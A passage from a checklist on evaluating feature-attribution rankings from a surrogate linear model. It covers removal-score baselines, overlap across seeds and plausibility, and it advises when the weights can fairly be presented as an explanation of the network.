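6. The same removal scores for a random ranking and a frequency list.
7. The overlap between rankings from different seeds, and whether each seed involved retraining the network or only refitting the surrogate.
8. Overlap with a known rationale, if there is one, under the heading of plausibility.

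If the measured changes follow the predicted order but not the predicted sizes, publishing the ranking without the contributions is reasonable. If the order is also wrong, the weights may still describe the linear model, but they should not be presented as an explanation of the network.
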